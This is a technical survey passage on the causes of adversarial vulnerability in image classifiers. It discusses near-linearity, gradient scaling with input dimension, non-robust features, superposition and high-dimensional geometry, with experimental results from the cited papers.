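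Near-linearity might also explain why an image that fools one network often fools others. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks trained on the same data all resemble the same linear classifier. When the maxout network and softmax regression both misclassified an image, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the maxout and RBF networks.

These results fit the linear explanation but don't establish it. A budget of 0.25 lets each pixel change by a quarter of the range from black to white, which is easily visible. A single step succeeds whenever the loss keeps rising along the gradient's sign, even if it rises much more slowly than it would if it were linear.

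### How gradients grow with image size

Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that the worst shift can grow in proportion to the number of inputs, which holds if the weights stay the same size. But developers start training with smaller weights when a neuron has more inputs, and Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues corrected the estimate in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*. A neuron with d inputs usually starts with random weights of typical size proportional to 1/√d, which keeps signals from growing or fading as they pass through the layers. The absolute values of these d weights add up to a total proportional to d/√d = √d, the same growth as in the first table.

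Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that this √d growth holds for whole ReLU networks at their starting weights, almost regardless of how many layers they have or how the layers are connected. Extra layers create more paths from a pixel to the output, but they also put more small weights on each path, and the two effects cancel. The proof doesn't cover residual networks, in which some connections skip layers.

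Training could undo this growth, so they checked trained networks too. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels wide by copying neighbouring pixels, and trained networks with the same number of parameters at each size. Going from 32 to 256 pixels multiplies d by 64 and √d by 8. After ordinary training, the gradient's ℓ1 norm still grew in proportion to √d. Vulnerability rose with it, although clean accuracy stayed the same.

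Copying pixels adds no information, so the images themselves can't have caused the increase. The increase also shrank as adversarial training got stronger, and eventually disappeared. The attacks in this experiment were tiny, at 0.08% of the pixel range or about a fifth of a brightness step, so the results are weak evidence about larger budgets such as 8/255.

### Linear classifiers that are not vulnerable

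In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) objected that the score can also grow with the number of inputs. If the score and the shift both double, the attacker gains no advantage.

In one experiment, linear support vector machines, which seek the widest gap between two classes, were trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. One used 28 × 28 pixel images and the other used the same images enlarged to 200 × 200. Both had an error rate of 2.7%. Making them misclassify 99% of the digits took a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones, a typical change of about 0.16 per pixel in both cases. If vulnerability had grown with the square root of the number of pixels, the larger images would have been about seven times easier to attack.

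The size of the weights can explain the apparent conflict between the two enlargement experiments. Enlarging the digits turns each pixel into about 51 similar ones. A support vector machine penalises large weights, and the penalty is smallest when each copy gets 1/51 of the original weight, so the sum of the absolute weights stays the same. A deep network's random starting weights shrink only by a factor of √51, or about 7, so the sum of their absolute values grows about sevenfold. Ordinary training probably leaves much of that increase in place.

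Tanay and Griffin also constructed a linear problem with no adversarial examples. The images were 100 × 100 pixels, with random noise in the left half. The right half was black in one class and white in the other. A support vector machine learned to ignore the noise and give all 5,000 pixels on the right about the same weight. To reach the decision boundary, an attacker has to change each of those pixels by about 0.5, which turns the right half grey. A person would also see that image as halfway between the classes.

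This example has 10,000 inputs, like the earlier one, where a change of 0.01 was enough because the inputs were independent and their contributions to the score mostly cancelled, keeping it small. Here the relevant pixels all change together, so the difference between the classes' scores adds up as efficiently as the attack's changes do. A linear classifier is vulnerable only if the sum of its absolute weights is large compared with that difference. Photographs fall between these extremes because neighbouring pixels usually have similar values.

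Tanay and Griffin's third objection was about how the perturbations look. Those that fool linear classifiers on digits are plainly visible and resemble the average image of a 3 minus the average image of a 7, while the perturbation that fooled GoogLeNet looked like faint noise. They concluded that the position of the decision boundary relative to the data matters more than linearity. Their examples show that linear behaviour in many dimensions isn't sufficient for vulnerability, but not that deep networks fail for some other reason, because a deep network could still have a gradient that is large compared with its margins.

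### One gradient step on a random network

Networks with random weights meet that condition almost automatically, and mathematicians have proved it for increasingly realistic designs. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) gives the latest result, for convolutional networks that sort images into two classes by the sign of a single output. For any fixed image with values between −1 and 1, a random network of this kind has at least a 95% chance of changing its answer after one gradient step. The length of the step doesn't grow with d, the number of values in the image, whereas the length of the image vector normally grows as √d, so the perturbation shrinks relative to the image as 1/√d.

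The proof is easiest to follow for an attacker who moves downhill continuously and keeps updating the gradient. It rests on three facts that hold with high probability:

1. The output at the original image is at most some constant a in absolute value.
2. The gradient there has a length of at least some constant C.
3. Within a distance of 2a/C, the gradient changes by at most C/3.

If a = 1, C = 0.5 and the output is positive, the gradient has a length of at least 0.5 − 0.17 = 0.33 everywhere within a distance of 4. Over that distance the output falls by at least 4 × 0.33 = 1.33, from at most 1 to below zero. An ImageNet photograph with values of typical size 0.5 has a length of about 194, so a perturbation of length 4 would be about 2% of the photograph's length.

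The third fact is the hardest to prove. As the image grows, the gradient spreads over so many values that none of them matters much, and small changes throughout the network can no longer alter the gradient much. Daniely and Mehalel also had to show that a random convolution can't stretch any signal by more than a constant factor. They did this by splitting signals into frequencies and bounding each part separately.

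Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) had used the same three ingredients for simpler networks in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*. In their setting, moving by a distance r changes the gradient by only about r/√d, while the gradient's length stays near 1, so the gradient can be very stable even though the network is not exactly linear. For ReLU networks, they noted that one fixed direction works for almost any input, which matches the observation that a single perturbation can fool a trained network on many images.

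This line of work began with *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Shacham, 2020), which assumed that each layer is much narrower than the one before. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extended the result to other kinds of neuron. The theorem for convolutional networks still requires that the number of layers stay fixed as the images grow, that the layers not widen too quickly, and that the neurons respond smoothly, which excludes ReLU. Daniely and Mehalel expect similar ideas to work for ReLU.

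Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021) proved in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* that random ReLU networks with a fixed number of layers are vulnerable because they are nearly linear around each input. They also found that some extremely deep random networks give almost the same output for every input, so these networks have no adversarial examples but are also useless as classifiers.

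### From random to trained networks

A random network hasn't learned anything, so its answer for an image is arbitrary, and reversing that answer with a small change hardly counts as an error. Training can increase the margins or make the gradient smaller or less stable, and any of these effects could mean the proofs no longer apply. Bartlett and colleagues left open whether trained networks remain nearly linear.

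Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, proved that training can produce a non-robust two-layer ReLU network even when a robust one exists. Their training examples have length √d and are nearly orthogonal. One robust network for such data has a neuron for each example that is active on that example and off on all the others, so changing its answer takes a perturbation of length on the order of √d. But if the number of examples is proportional to d and they are close enough to orthogonal, a perturbation of constant length reverses the trained network's answer on every example.

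The perturbation is the sum of all the training examples of one class minus the sum of those of the other, scaled down. When the classes have equally many examples, it is proportional to the difference between the class averages, which is the weight vector of a basic linear classifier. The same perturbation works on every network to which the training can converge. This agrees well with Goodfellow and colleagues' idea that networks trained on the same data share a linear component.

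The theorem applies only when the number of training examples is roughly equal to or less than the number of input values, whereas CIFAR-10 has about 16 times as many training images as values per image. Photographs are also far from being at right angles to one another. But in experiments with much larger artificial datasets, Vardi and colleagues found that the same perturbation still changed almost every answer. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) adds that such networks can be vulnerable even when they classify new examples correctly. In the setting it studies, a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example is just as accurate but withstands perturbations of length on the order of √d.

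### Exact linearity and a stable gradient

For a trained ReLU network, a computer can find every point on a line where some neuron switches and a new linear piece begins. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, did this for the line between an image and its adversarial version from the fast gradient sign method. The line crossed many pieces, so the network was not exactly linear along it. In one set of ordinarily trained networks, the median line in the attack direction had 1.36 times as many pieces per unit of length as a line in a random direction.

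Many pieces could still have nearly the same slope, as in the example where 20 of 1,000 neurons switch off. Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the line and found an average error of more than 250%. They concluded that the linear explanation rests on a false assumption.

These networks are neither exactly linear nor close to it in every direction, but the effect of an attack depends only on the slope along its own path. Suppose the gradient at the image has length 1 and points along the path. Farther on, the slope along the path is 0.7, and the gradient has gained a sideways component of 2.5. The difference between the two gradients has length √(0.3² + 2.5²), or about 2.5, an error of 250%. Yet the output at that point is still changing at 70% of the predicted rate. The measured error therefore doesn't show how well the straight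 line predicts the effect of the attack.

Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues (2026), in *How Local Is Local Enough?*, measured both on modern ImageNet networks. They first recorded how far an image can move in random directions before the network's internal features differ from the linear prediction by more than 10% in size or direction. The table gives the median distance in grey levels, where one grey level is a typical change of 1/255 per pixel value.

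| Network | Random starting weights | After training |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| ViT-S/16 (a vision transformer) | 6.9 | 0.16 |
| ConvNeXt-T (a convolutional network) | 13.2 | 0.12 |

In two of the three networks, training shortened the nearly linear range by a factor of about 40 or more. This partly answers Bartlett and colleagues' question, and it means that theorems about random networks don't automatically apply to trained ones. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows changes of up to 8 grey levels, far outside the range in which the linear prediction is accurate to within 10%.

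Yet fooling an ordinary network takes far less than 8 grey levels. DeepFool's first step, which goes just past the boundary predicted by a linear approximation, had a median size of only 0.06 to 0.13 grey levels across four networks. If the networks were exactly linear, this step would always change the classification. It did so for only 8.5% to 39.4% of images, but it typically moved the difference between the two classes' scores by 66% to 94% of the predicted amount. DeepFool usually needed only a few more steps to cross the boundary.

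The prediction became less accurate with larger steps. Szymkowiak and colleagues also tested ODIN, a method that detects unfamiliar images by taking one step of 0.357 grey levels along the sign of a gradient. The network's confidence score moved in the predicted direction for at least 97.8% of images, but typically by only 31% to 64% of the predicted amount.

Small changes add up in trained networks roughly as the linear explanation requires, over the very short distances that matter for ordinary networks. There is less support for the claim that networks are "too linear", because robust networks seem to differ from ordinary ones mainly in having smaller gradients, not in being less linear. In a ResNet-50, adversarial training left the nearly linear range almost unchanged, at 0.20 to 0.23 grey levels, but at the largest training budget it made the predicted response to a random perturbation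 about 40 times smaller. Sotoudeh and Thakur's adversarially trained networks even crossed fewer linear pieces than ordinary ones.

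## How learned features create vulnerability

Large gradients make a network vulnerable, but they don't explain why ordinary training leaves it so sensitive to patterns people can't see. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that many of these patterns help predict the label. A network trained only for accuracy will use any pattern that helps, and some helpful patterns are so faint that a small perturbation can reverse them.

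### Robust and non-robust features

Suppose there are two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1. Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over the data. A feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label, so that for some ρ above zero

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ,

where E is the average over the data. It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero even after an attacker has perturbed every image to make y · f as low as the budget allows:

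E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, with γ > 0.

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition, but an attacker can push the average of y · f below zero. Suppose this average is 0.6. If the worst perturbations lower it by 0.2, it is still 0.4 and the feature is robust. If they lower it by 0.9, it becomes −0.3 and the feature points to the wrong class on average.

In this framework, a classifier adds up weighted features. Ordinary training favors useful features whether or not they are robust.

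### Training on filtered images

Nobody can list a photograph's non-robust features and delete them, so Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network as a filter. They made a new version of the CIFAR-10 training set as follows:

1. Take a training image, such as a dog, and record the activity it produces in the robust network's last layer before the class scores.
2. Start from another training image, chosen at random, and adjust its pixels until it produces nearly the same activity.
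3. Label the result "dog".

Patterns that the robust network ignores should stay roughly as they were in the randomly chosen image, so they no longer help predict the label. The researchers then trained a new network normally on the filtered images and tested it on ordinary test images. As a control, they repeated the procedure with a normally trained network as the filter. The table gives accuracies in percent and perturbation budgets in the ℓ2 norm.

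| Training | Clean | Budget 0.25 | Budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25 | 4.49 | 0.0 |
| Ordinary, filtered by an ordinary network | 87.68 | 0.82 | 0.0 |
| Ordinary, filtered by a robust network | 85.40 | 48.20 | 21.85 |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83 | 82.48 | 70.90 |

The third network was not attacked during training, yet it became much more robust than the first. Vulnerability therefore depends partly on the patterns in the training data. But at a budget of 0.5, filtering recovered less than a third of the robustness that adversarial training provided.

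Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, repeated this experiment with AutoAttack and measured a robust accuracy of 18.93% at the same budget, close to the original figure. They measured only 12.37% in an ℓ∞ test at 4/255, which is harder because it allows perturbations with an ℓ2 length of up to 0.87. The results support their conclusion that changing the data alone isn't enough to make a network robust.

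### Training on wrong labels

The second experiment tested whether non-robust features are enough to classify images. Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary network, used PGD to perturb each training image towards another class with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, and labelled the image as that class. In one version, they chose the new class at random. In the other, they always used the next class in the CIFAR-10 list, so they labelled every dog "frog" and every frog "horse".

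Nearly all these labels look wrong to a person. A network that learned from the visible objects in the second version would call a real frog a "horse" and get almost every clean test image wrong. The researchers trained new networks on the relabelled images and tested them on clean, correctly labelled images. They did the same with a version of ImageNet that sorts animals into nine broad groups.

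| Training labels | CIFAR-10 (%) | Nine-group ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Random class | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Next class in the list | 43.7 | 64.4 |

In the next-class version, the visible dog predicted the label "frog" during training just as the perturbation did, but relying on the dog would give wrong answers on clean images. The 43.7% accuracy must therefore come mainly from something in the perturbations that also helps identify real frogs. The network gave the next class in the list, the answer the visible object would suggest, on only 16.2% of the CIFAR-10 test images. When the researchers computed the perturbations on an adversarially trained network instead, a new network trained on the resulting images gave the true label 5.8% of the time and the next class 65.5% of the time.

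The result with random labels is partly confounded. Visible features don't predict random labels at first, but a perturbation towards "frog" may add a faint trace of something visibly frog-like. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, trained a linear classifier on the randomly relabelled images using only ten provably robust features. It scored 23.5% on the clean test set, well above the 10% expected from guessing. With the next-class labels it scored 6.81%, with no sign of the same problem. The 43.7% obtained with next-class labels is therefore better evidence than the 63.3% obtained with random labels.

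### Why attacks transfer between networks

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed transfer to similar weights, because they thought networks trained for the same task all resemble one linear classifier. A perturbation made for one network would then fool another if it was large enough and pointed partly in the same direction as the second network's gradient. They acknowledged that this doesn't explain every shared mistake.

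Non-robust features could explain the similarity. If a faint pattern predicts "frog" in the data, networks trained separately on that data are all likely to use it, and a perturbation that adds the pattern will affect them all. If this explanation is correct, a new network should also learn something true about the target class from perturbations, which similar weights alone would not imply. The experiment with wrong labels confirmed this prediction.

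Ilyas and colleagues also trained five architectures on the next-class images, whose perturbations had been computed on a ResNet-50. Architectures that learned more from these images were also more vulnerable, after ordinary training, to attacks transferred from the ResNet-50. This fits the idea that they use features similar to the ResNet-50's, but it is a correlation across only five architectures, and some other similarity to the ResNet-50 could explain both results.

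### A model in which accuracy and robustness conflict

If non-robust features help to classify clean images, giving them up should cost accuracy. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved this for a simple artificial problem. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input has two kinds of feature:

- One strong feature equals y with probability p, say 95%, and −y otherwise.
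- Each of d weak features is a random number from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

A single weak feature is only slightly correlated with the label y, but the average of all d weak features has mean ηy and standard deviation 1/√d. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the mean is three standard deviations from zero, so the sign of the average gives the right label more than 99% of the time, compared with 95% for the strong feature.

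An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 2η, or 0.06, can shift the mean of every weak feature from ηy to −ηy. The weak features then have the same distribution as in the other class, and a classifier that relies on their average is right less than 1% of the time. The strong feature, which is always +1 or −1, barely changes. The same perturbation also fools every other classifier that has learned to average the weak features, which is a simple case of transfer.

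No classifier can avoid the conflict. Consider an input whose strong feature is +1 and whose weak features match class −1. In clean data, such an input belongs to class −1, and the strong feature happens to be wrong, which occurs in 5% of cases. Under attack, an identical-looking input can come from class +1 with its weak features reversed, which occurs in 95% of cases. The classifier has to give both the same answer. Since 95% is 19 times 5%, Tsipras and colleagues could show that a clean error rate of δ limits robust accuracy to

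p/(1 − p) · δ = 19δ.

A classifier with 99% clean accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% clean accuracy and 95% robust accuracy. More training data wouldn't help, because the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy is inherent in the problem.

Ilyas and colleagues analysed a related problem, in which each class follows a normal distribution and the most accurate classifier weights each measurement by its mean divided by its variance. Suppose one measurement has means of ±1 and a variance of 1, and another has means of ±0.1 and a variance of 0.0025. The classifier gives them weights of 1 and 40. The second is more accurate, but changing it by just 0.2 makes a typical example of one class look typical of the other.

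For small ℓ2 budgets and a slightly simplified attacker, they showed that adversarial training replaces each variance σ² with

σ²/2 + 1/λ + √(σ²/λ + σ⁴/4),

where λ falls as the budget grows. If λ = 4, the two variances become about 1.46 and 0.28, and the weights become 0.69 and 0.36. Training against the attacker acts as if the data were noisier, and this matters most for the measurement that had very little noise.

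It is uncertain whether the same conflict exists for photographs. Robust networks have clean accuracy 4 to 14 points lower than ordinary networks of the same design, which fits the theory, but larger networks and more data have raised both clean and robust accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues also describe a problem for which a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, but ordinary training finds one that is non-robust because it uses a predictive feature it doesn't need.

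### Perturbations without useful features

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial perturbations carry no useful features. He trained ten extra ResNet-18s and searched for perturbations that made the attacked network choose the target class while the other ten still gave the correct label. This search penalises patterns the networks share. The table compares these perturbations with ordinary PGD perturbations on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The last two columns show results from repeating the wrong-label experiment with next-class labels.

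| Perturbations | Fool the attacked network (%) | Fool a new network (%) | New training: true class (%) | New training: next class (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.6 | 52.1 | 23.7 | 40.4 |
| Nakkiran's method | 98.6 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 75.9 |

Nakkiran's perturbations almost never transferred, and a new network trained on them learned nothing useful about clean images. Even with PGD, the new network followed the visible objects more often than the perturbations, unlike in the original experiment. With an ℓ2 budget of 2.5, the PGD results were 33.2% for the true class and 27.3% for the next class, so the balance between objects and perturbations depends on how the experimenter makes the perturbations.

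In a second example, the data contained no faint predictive patterns. Nakkiran generated all-black and all-white images with slight pixel noise and gave 10% of them the wrong label. The pixel values were around −1 and +1, and a simple linear classifier could tell the two kinds apart under perturbations of up to 0.9. Nakkiran also trained a ResNet-18 until it fitted 99.9% of 10,000 such images, including the wrong labels. A perturbation of 0.01 then changed its answer on almost every test image. The network had still been robust after a single pass through the data, and became vulnerable by memorising the wrong labels.

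Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features. They also pointed out that perturbations without useful features failed to transfer, as their account predicts. This reply seems right, because Nakkiran had to search for perturbations that other networks ignore, while ordinary PGD found ones that transferred more than half the time.

Nakkiran also objected to the definition of non-robust features. For any robust feature, we can construct a non-robust one that takes the same values on all real images and differs only on perturbed ones. Every dataset therefore has non-robust features under this definition, so we learn little about a dataset from knowing that it has them. The wrong-label experiment is stronger evidence, because features constructed this way wouldn't help a new network classify clean images.

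### Usefulness outside the original task

Li and colleagues asked whether non-robust features help with anything besides the task they came from. They trained networks without labels to match altered copies of the same image, fill in hidden parts of an image, or remove noise. They then trained a linear classifier on what each network had learned and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached with ordinary images.

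On CIFAR-10, training on images filtered by a robust network gave at least 79.1% of the normal accuracy with every training method, including ordinary training with labels. For images filtered by an ordinary network, the lowest figure was 30.7%. On TinyImageNet, images filtered by an ordinary network gave 64.5% of the normal accuracy in training with labels but only 14.1% in training to remove noise. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts for one kind of training rather than "real" features.

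This conclusion goes further than the evidence, because the original definition requires only that a feature predict the label. A pattern that separates cats from dogs may not help much in filling in a missing patch of fur. The results do weaken the view that vulnerability is only a property of the data, because the training task affects which patterns a network uses. Attacks also transferred well between different architectures trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when both were ResNet-50s.

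### Superposition

Another explanation concerns how a network stores its features. In many networks, a feature seems to correspond to a direction in a layer's activity, and the layer's state is a sum of these directions, each multiplied by how active its feature is. A layer with two dimensions can hold only two directions at right angles, but it can store more features if their directions are not all at right angles. This arrangement is called superposition, and Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied it in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Superposition works well when features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once.

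When a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, the features interfere with each other. For example, three features can be represented in two dimensions by directions of length 1 that are 120 degrees apart. The inner product of any two directions is −1/2. To read a feature, the network takes the inner product of the layer's state with that feature's direction. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the three readings are 1, −1/2 and −1/2, so activating one feature lowers the readings of the other two. A ReLU would remove these negative readings, but an attacker who lowers the strengths of the second and third features by 0.2 each still raises the reading of the first by 0.2 without changing its strength.

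Suppose a network must identify which of four classes has the most evidence, and it stores the evidence for all four in two dimensions. Classes 1 and 3 have opposite directions, as do classes 2 and 4. Each class's score is therefore its own evidence minus the evidence for the opposite class. An attacker may change each input by 0.1.

| Class | Evidence before | Evidence after | Score before | Score after |
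|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.10 | −0.55 | −0.35 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.00 | −0.20 | −0.40 |

The input still has more evidence for class 1 than for any other class, but the network now classifies it as class 2. Half of the attack's effect comes from classes 3 and 4, which are irrelevant to the choice between 1 and 2. The same attack would fail with four dimensions and directions at right angles.

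### Changing superposition and robustness

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the link between superposition and adversarial vulnerability in both directions in small artificial networks. Each network had to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. The attacker tried to increase the reconstruction error with a perturbation 10% as long as a typical input.

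To change superposition, they trained 30 networks on data in which each feature was active between 10% and 100% of the time. Sparser data led the networks to store more features per dimension, and vulnerability rose too, apart from a dip when the features settled into opposite pairs. To change robustness, they trained further networks on a mixture of clean and perturbed inputs. These networks stored fewer features per dimension than the first 30 did on equally sparse data. In a comparison of two networks, the non-robust one had about twice as much interference between features.

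The first intervention has a confound, because changing how often features are active also changes the test inputs. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should make the sparser networks look more robust, so it can't explain the trend. The second intervention avoids the problem by comparing networks trained on equally sparse data. It also showed that robustness depends on more than the amount of superposition, since adversarially trained networks were often more robust than expected from their number of features per dimension.

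For real images, Gorton and Lewis could test only whether robustness affects superposition. They used ResNet-18s trained on ImageNet against ℓ2 perturbations with budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5. Nobody knows the true features of such a network, so they used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to rebuild a layer's activity from a few directions in a large learned dictionary. The autoencoder's error was smaller for more robust ResNet-18s. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and could think of no other explanation, but adversarial training might also make the activity easier to rebuild by simplifying it, for instance by confining it to fewer dimensions.

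They also counted how many dictionary features were active. In the last stage of the network, the average rose from 126 for clean images to 351 under PGD, but only to 128 under the fast gradient sign method. The PGD result is consistent with interference, but it is only a correlation, because any attack that drives a network into an unusual state might activate more features.

### Predicting attacks from interference

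Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used a task like the four-class example. Their network squeezes its inputs through a layer with fewer dimensions than there are classes, without any ReLUs. For an attack from class s to class t, the best ℓ2 perturbation changes each input in proportion to

v · (w_t − w_s),

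where v is the direction that stores the input, and w_s and w_t are the directions from which the network reads the two classes. Perturbations found by PGD matched this formula closely, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97.

This match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the formula is the gradient of the difference between two scores in a linear network, and PGD should follow it with or without superposition. A more informative test used a layer with as many dimensions as classes. The network then stored the classes at right angles, and 1,000 attacks produced no adversarial examples. With the number of dimensions fixed, robust accuracy fell steadily as the number of classes grew.

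Stevinson and colleagues used the same task to test whether attacks transfer between networks. Using seven classes and two dimensions, they trained networks from different random starts on data with different correlations between classes. When the inputs were independent, the networks arranged their features differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. When classes tended to be active in fixed pairs, the arrangements were more alike and 33% transferred. When correlations linked all the classes in a circle, the arrangements were almost identical and 98% transferred. Rotating a whole arrangement makes no difference, because it leaves every inner product the same.

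They then tested whether the overlap between class directions in vision transformers with a narrow layer before the class scores predicted how an attack changed the scores of classes that were neither its source nor its target. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. This is partly because, with only two dimensions, two numbers determine all ten scores, so changing two of the scores largely determines how the other eight change. Without a narrow layer, stronger weight decay (a penalty on large weights) reduced the number of dimensions the network effectively used from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

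### Where the two accounts differ

Both explanations can be true, since a network could use a faint pattern in the data and store it in a direction that overlaps with others. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary. Still, the two explanations lead to different predictions in some cases.

| Case | If non-robust features are the cause | If superposition is the cause |
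|---|---|---|
| Same data, but room to store every feature at right angles | The network stays vulnerable | The network becomes robust |
| Faint predictive patterns removed from the data | The network becomes robust | It stays vulnerable if the remaining features overlap |
| Same data, but features arranged differently in two networks | Attacks still transfer | Attacks mostly fail to transfer |

In the first and third cases, the artificial networks behaved as the superposition account predicts. But their inputs contained no faint patterns of the kind Ilyas and colleagues describe, so these results aren't evidence against non-robust features in photographs. In the second case, filtered images made an image classifier partly robust. This supports the explanation based on non-robust features, although filtering may also leave a network with fewer features to store.

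The wrong-label experiment fits the non-robust features account best, because it tested one of that account's predictions. Gorton and Lewis suggest that superposition could also explain the result, if perturbations activate mixtures of useful features that interfere with one another. They offered this explanation after the result was known and didn't test it separately.

No comparable experiment shows that superposition causes vulnerability in image networks. The ResNet-18 study changed robustness and measured a stand-in for superposition, so it tested the effect of robustness on superposition rather than the reverse. The transformer study changed how tightly a network packed its classes, but its correlations describe which scores an attack moves, not how small a successful perturbation can be. Narrowing the layer from ten dimensions to two also cut clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 89.3% to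 58.7%. A decisive test would vary the packing while keeping the data and clean accuracy the same, and measure how far images lie from the decision boundary.

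## High dimension, limited data and the position of the decision boundary

Some explanations of adversarial vulnerability depend little on how a network computes or which features it learns. In one group, the cause is the geometry of high-dimensional space, where almost every point can lie close to an error even when errors are rare. In others, the cause is too little training data, networks that are too small, or a decision boundary that is closer to the images than it needs to be. If the geometric explanation is right, vulnerability may be unavoidable for any classifier, including human vision.

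### How rare errors can be close to every point

On a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, each coordinate of a point is typically about 1/√n in size. When n is large, almost all points therefore lie close to any given plane that cuts the sphere in half. Suppose a classifier gets one half of the sphere wrong. The table shows what fraction of the sphere lies in that half or within 0.1 of it.

| Dimensions | Share of the sphere |
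|---|---|
| 3 | 55% |
| 100 | 84% |
| 500 | 98.7% |
| 3,072 | over 99.9999% |

This effect, which mathematicians call concentration of measure, also applies to much smaller error regions. In 500 dimensions, a round cap that contains only 1% of the sphere still comes within about 0.10 of a typical point. A theorem called an isoperimetric inequality shows that if the errors fill 1% of the sphere in any other shape, the average point is at least as close to an error.

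Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, trained networks to classify points by which of two concentric spheres they were on. The spheres were in 500 dimensions and had radii of 1 and 1.3. After training on 50 million points, a small ReLU network made no errors on 20 million test points. The researchers then searched for errors by moving points only along their own sphere, so the true class never changed. They found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting points. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on the inner sphere were 1.25 apart.

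They also proved that if a classifier gets a share μ of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n,

where Φ⁻¹ is the same function as in randomised smoothing. With μ = 1% and n = 500, this is 2.33/22.4, or 0.10. Doubling the distance would require cutting the error rate from 1% to about one in 600,000. Across 60 networks of three designs, the measured distances were close to this limit whenever the error rate was high enough to measure.

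The limit disappears if the classifier makes no errors. A network with squared activations, whose decision boundary is an ellipsoid, learned a perfect solution from 50 million points and had no adversarial examples. When trained on a million points, it still made no errors on 20 million test points, but most of the 500 coefficients that define its boundary were wrong. The errors in the coefficients cancelled out on a typical point, but an attacker could look for directions in which they didn't. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another near-perfect robust classifier for the spheres, based on which points lie within a certain distance of one another. The geometry of this problem therefore puts even rare errors close to most points, but it doesn't make errors unavoidable.

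Real images are less like a sphere, because they vary far more in some directions than in others. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a region that contained 1% of MNIST digits and was an average distance of 6.59 from a digit. For a real network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance from a digit to the nearest error was only 1.3. The geometry of the digits therefore allows errors to be about five times as far away at a similar error rate.

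### Limits for every classifier

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a limit for images whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1. These images form a cube with n dimensions. Let U be the highest density of a class, relative to a class spread evenly over the whole cube. If the classifier assigns no more than half of the cube to that class, then with probability at least

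1 − U · exp(−2πε²)/(2πε),

a random image from the class is either misclassified already or has a differently classified point within an ℓ2 distance of ε. For an evenly spread class, U = 1, and a distance of 1 is enough for 99.97% of images. That is very small compared with the cube's diagonal, which is 55 for CIFAR-10.

Real classes are not spread evenly. Suppose each of the 3,072 values in a class of CIFAR-10 images covers only half of its range. The class then fills 1/2³⁰⁷² of the cube, so U is 2³⁰⁷², and the formula gives no guarantee until ε reaches about 18. A perturbation of that size is 37 times the standard budget of 0.5 and typically changes each value by a third of its range. Real photographs are probably even more concentrated, because neighbouring pixels have similar values. The theorem also guarantees almost nothing for most ℓ∞ budgets below 1, and Shafahi and colleagues found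 examples showing that a better proof couldn't improve it much.

*A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) raises a related objection. Most points in a high-dimensional region lie near its edge, but natural images may not be typical points. If they lie near the centre of their class's region, the argument doesn't explain why they are vulnerable.

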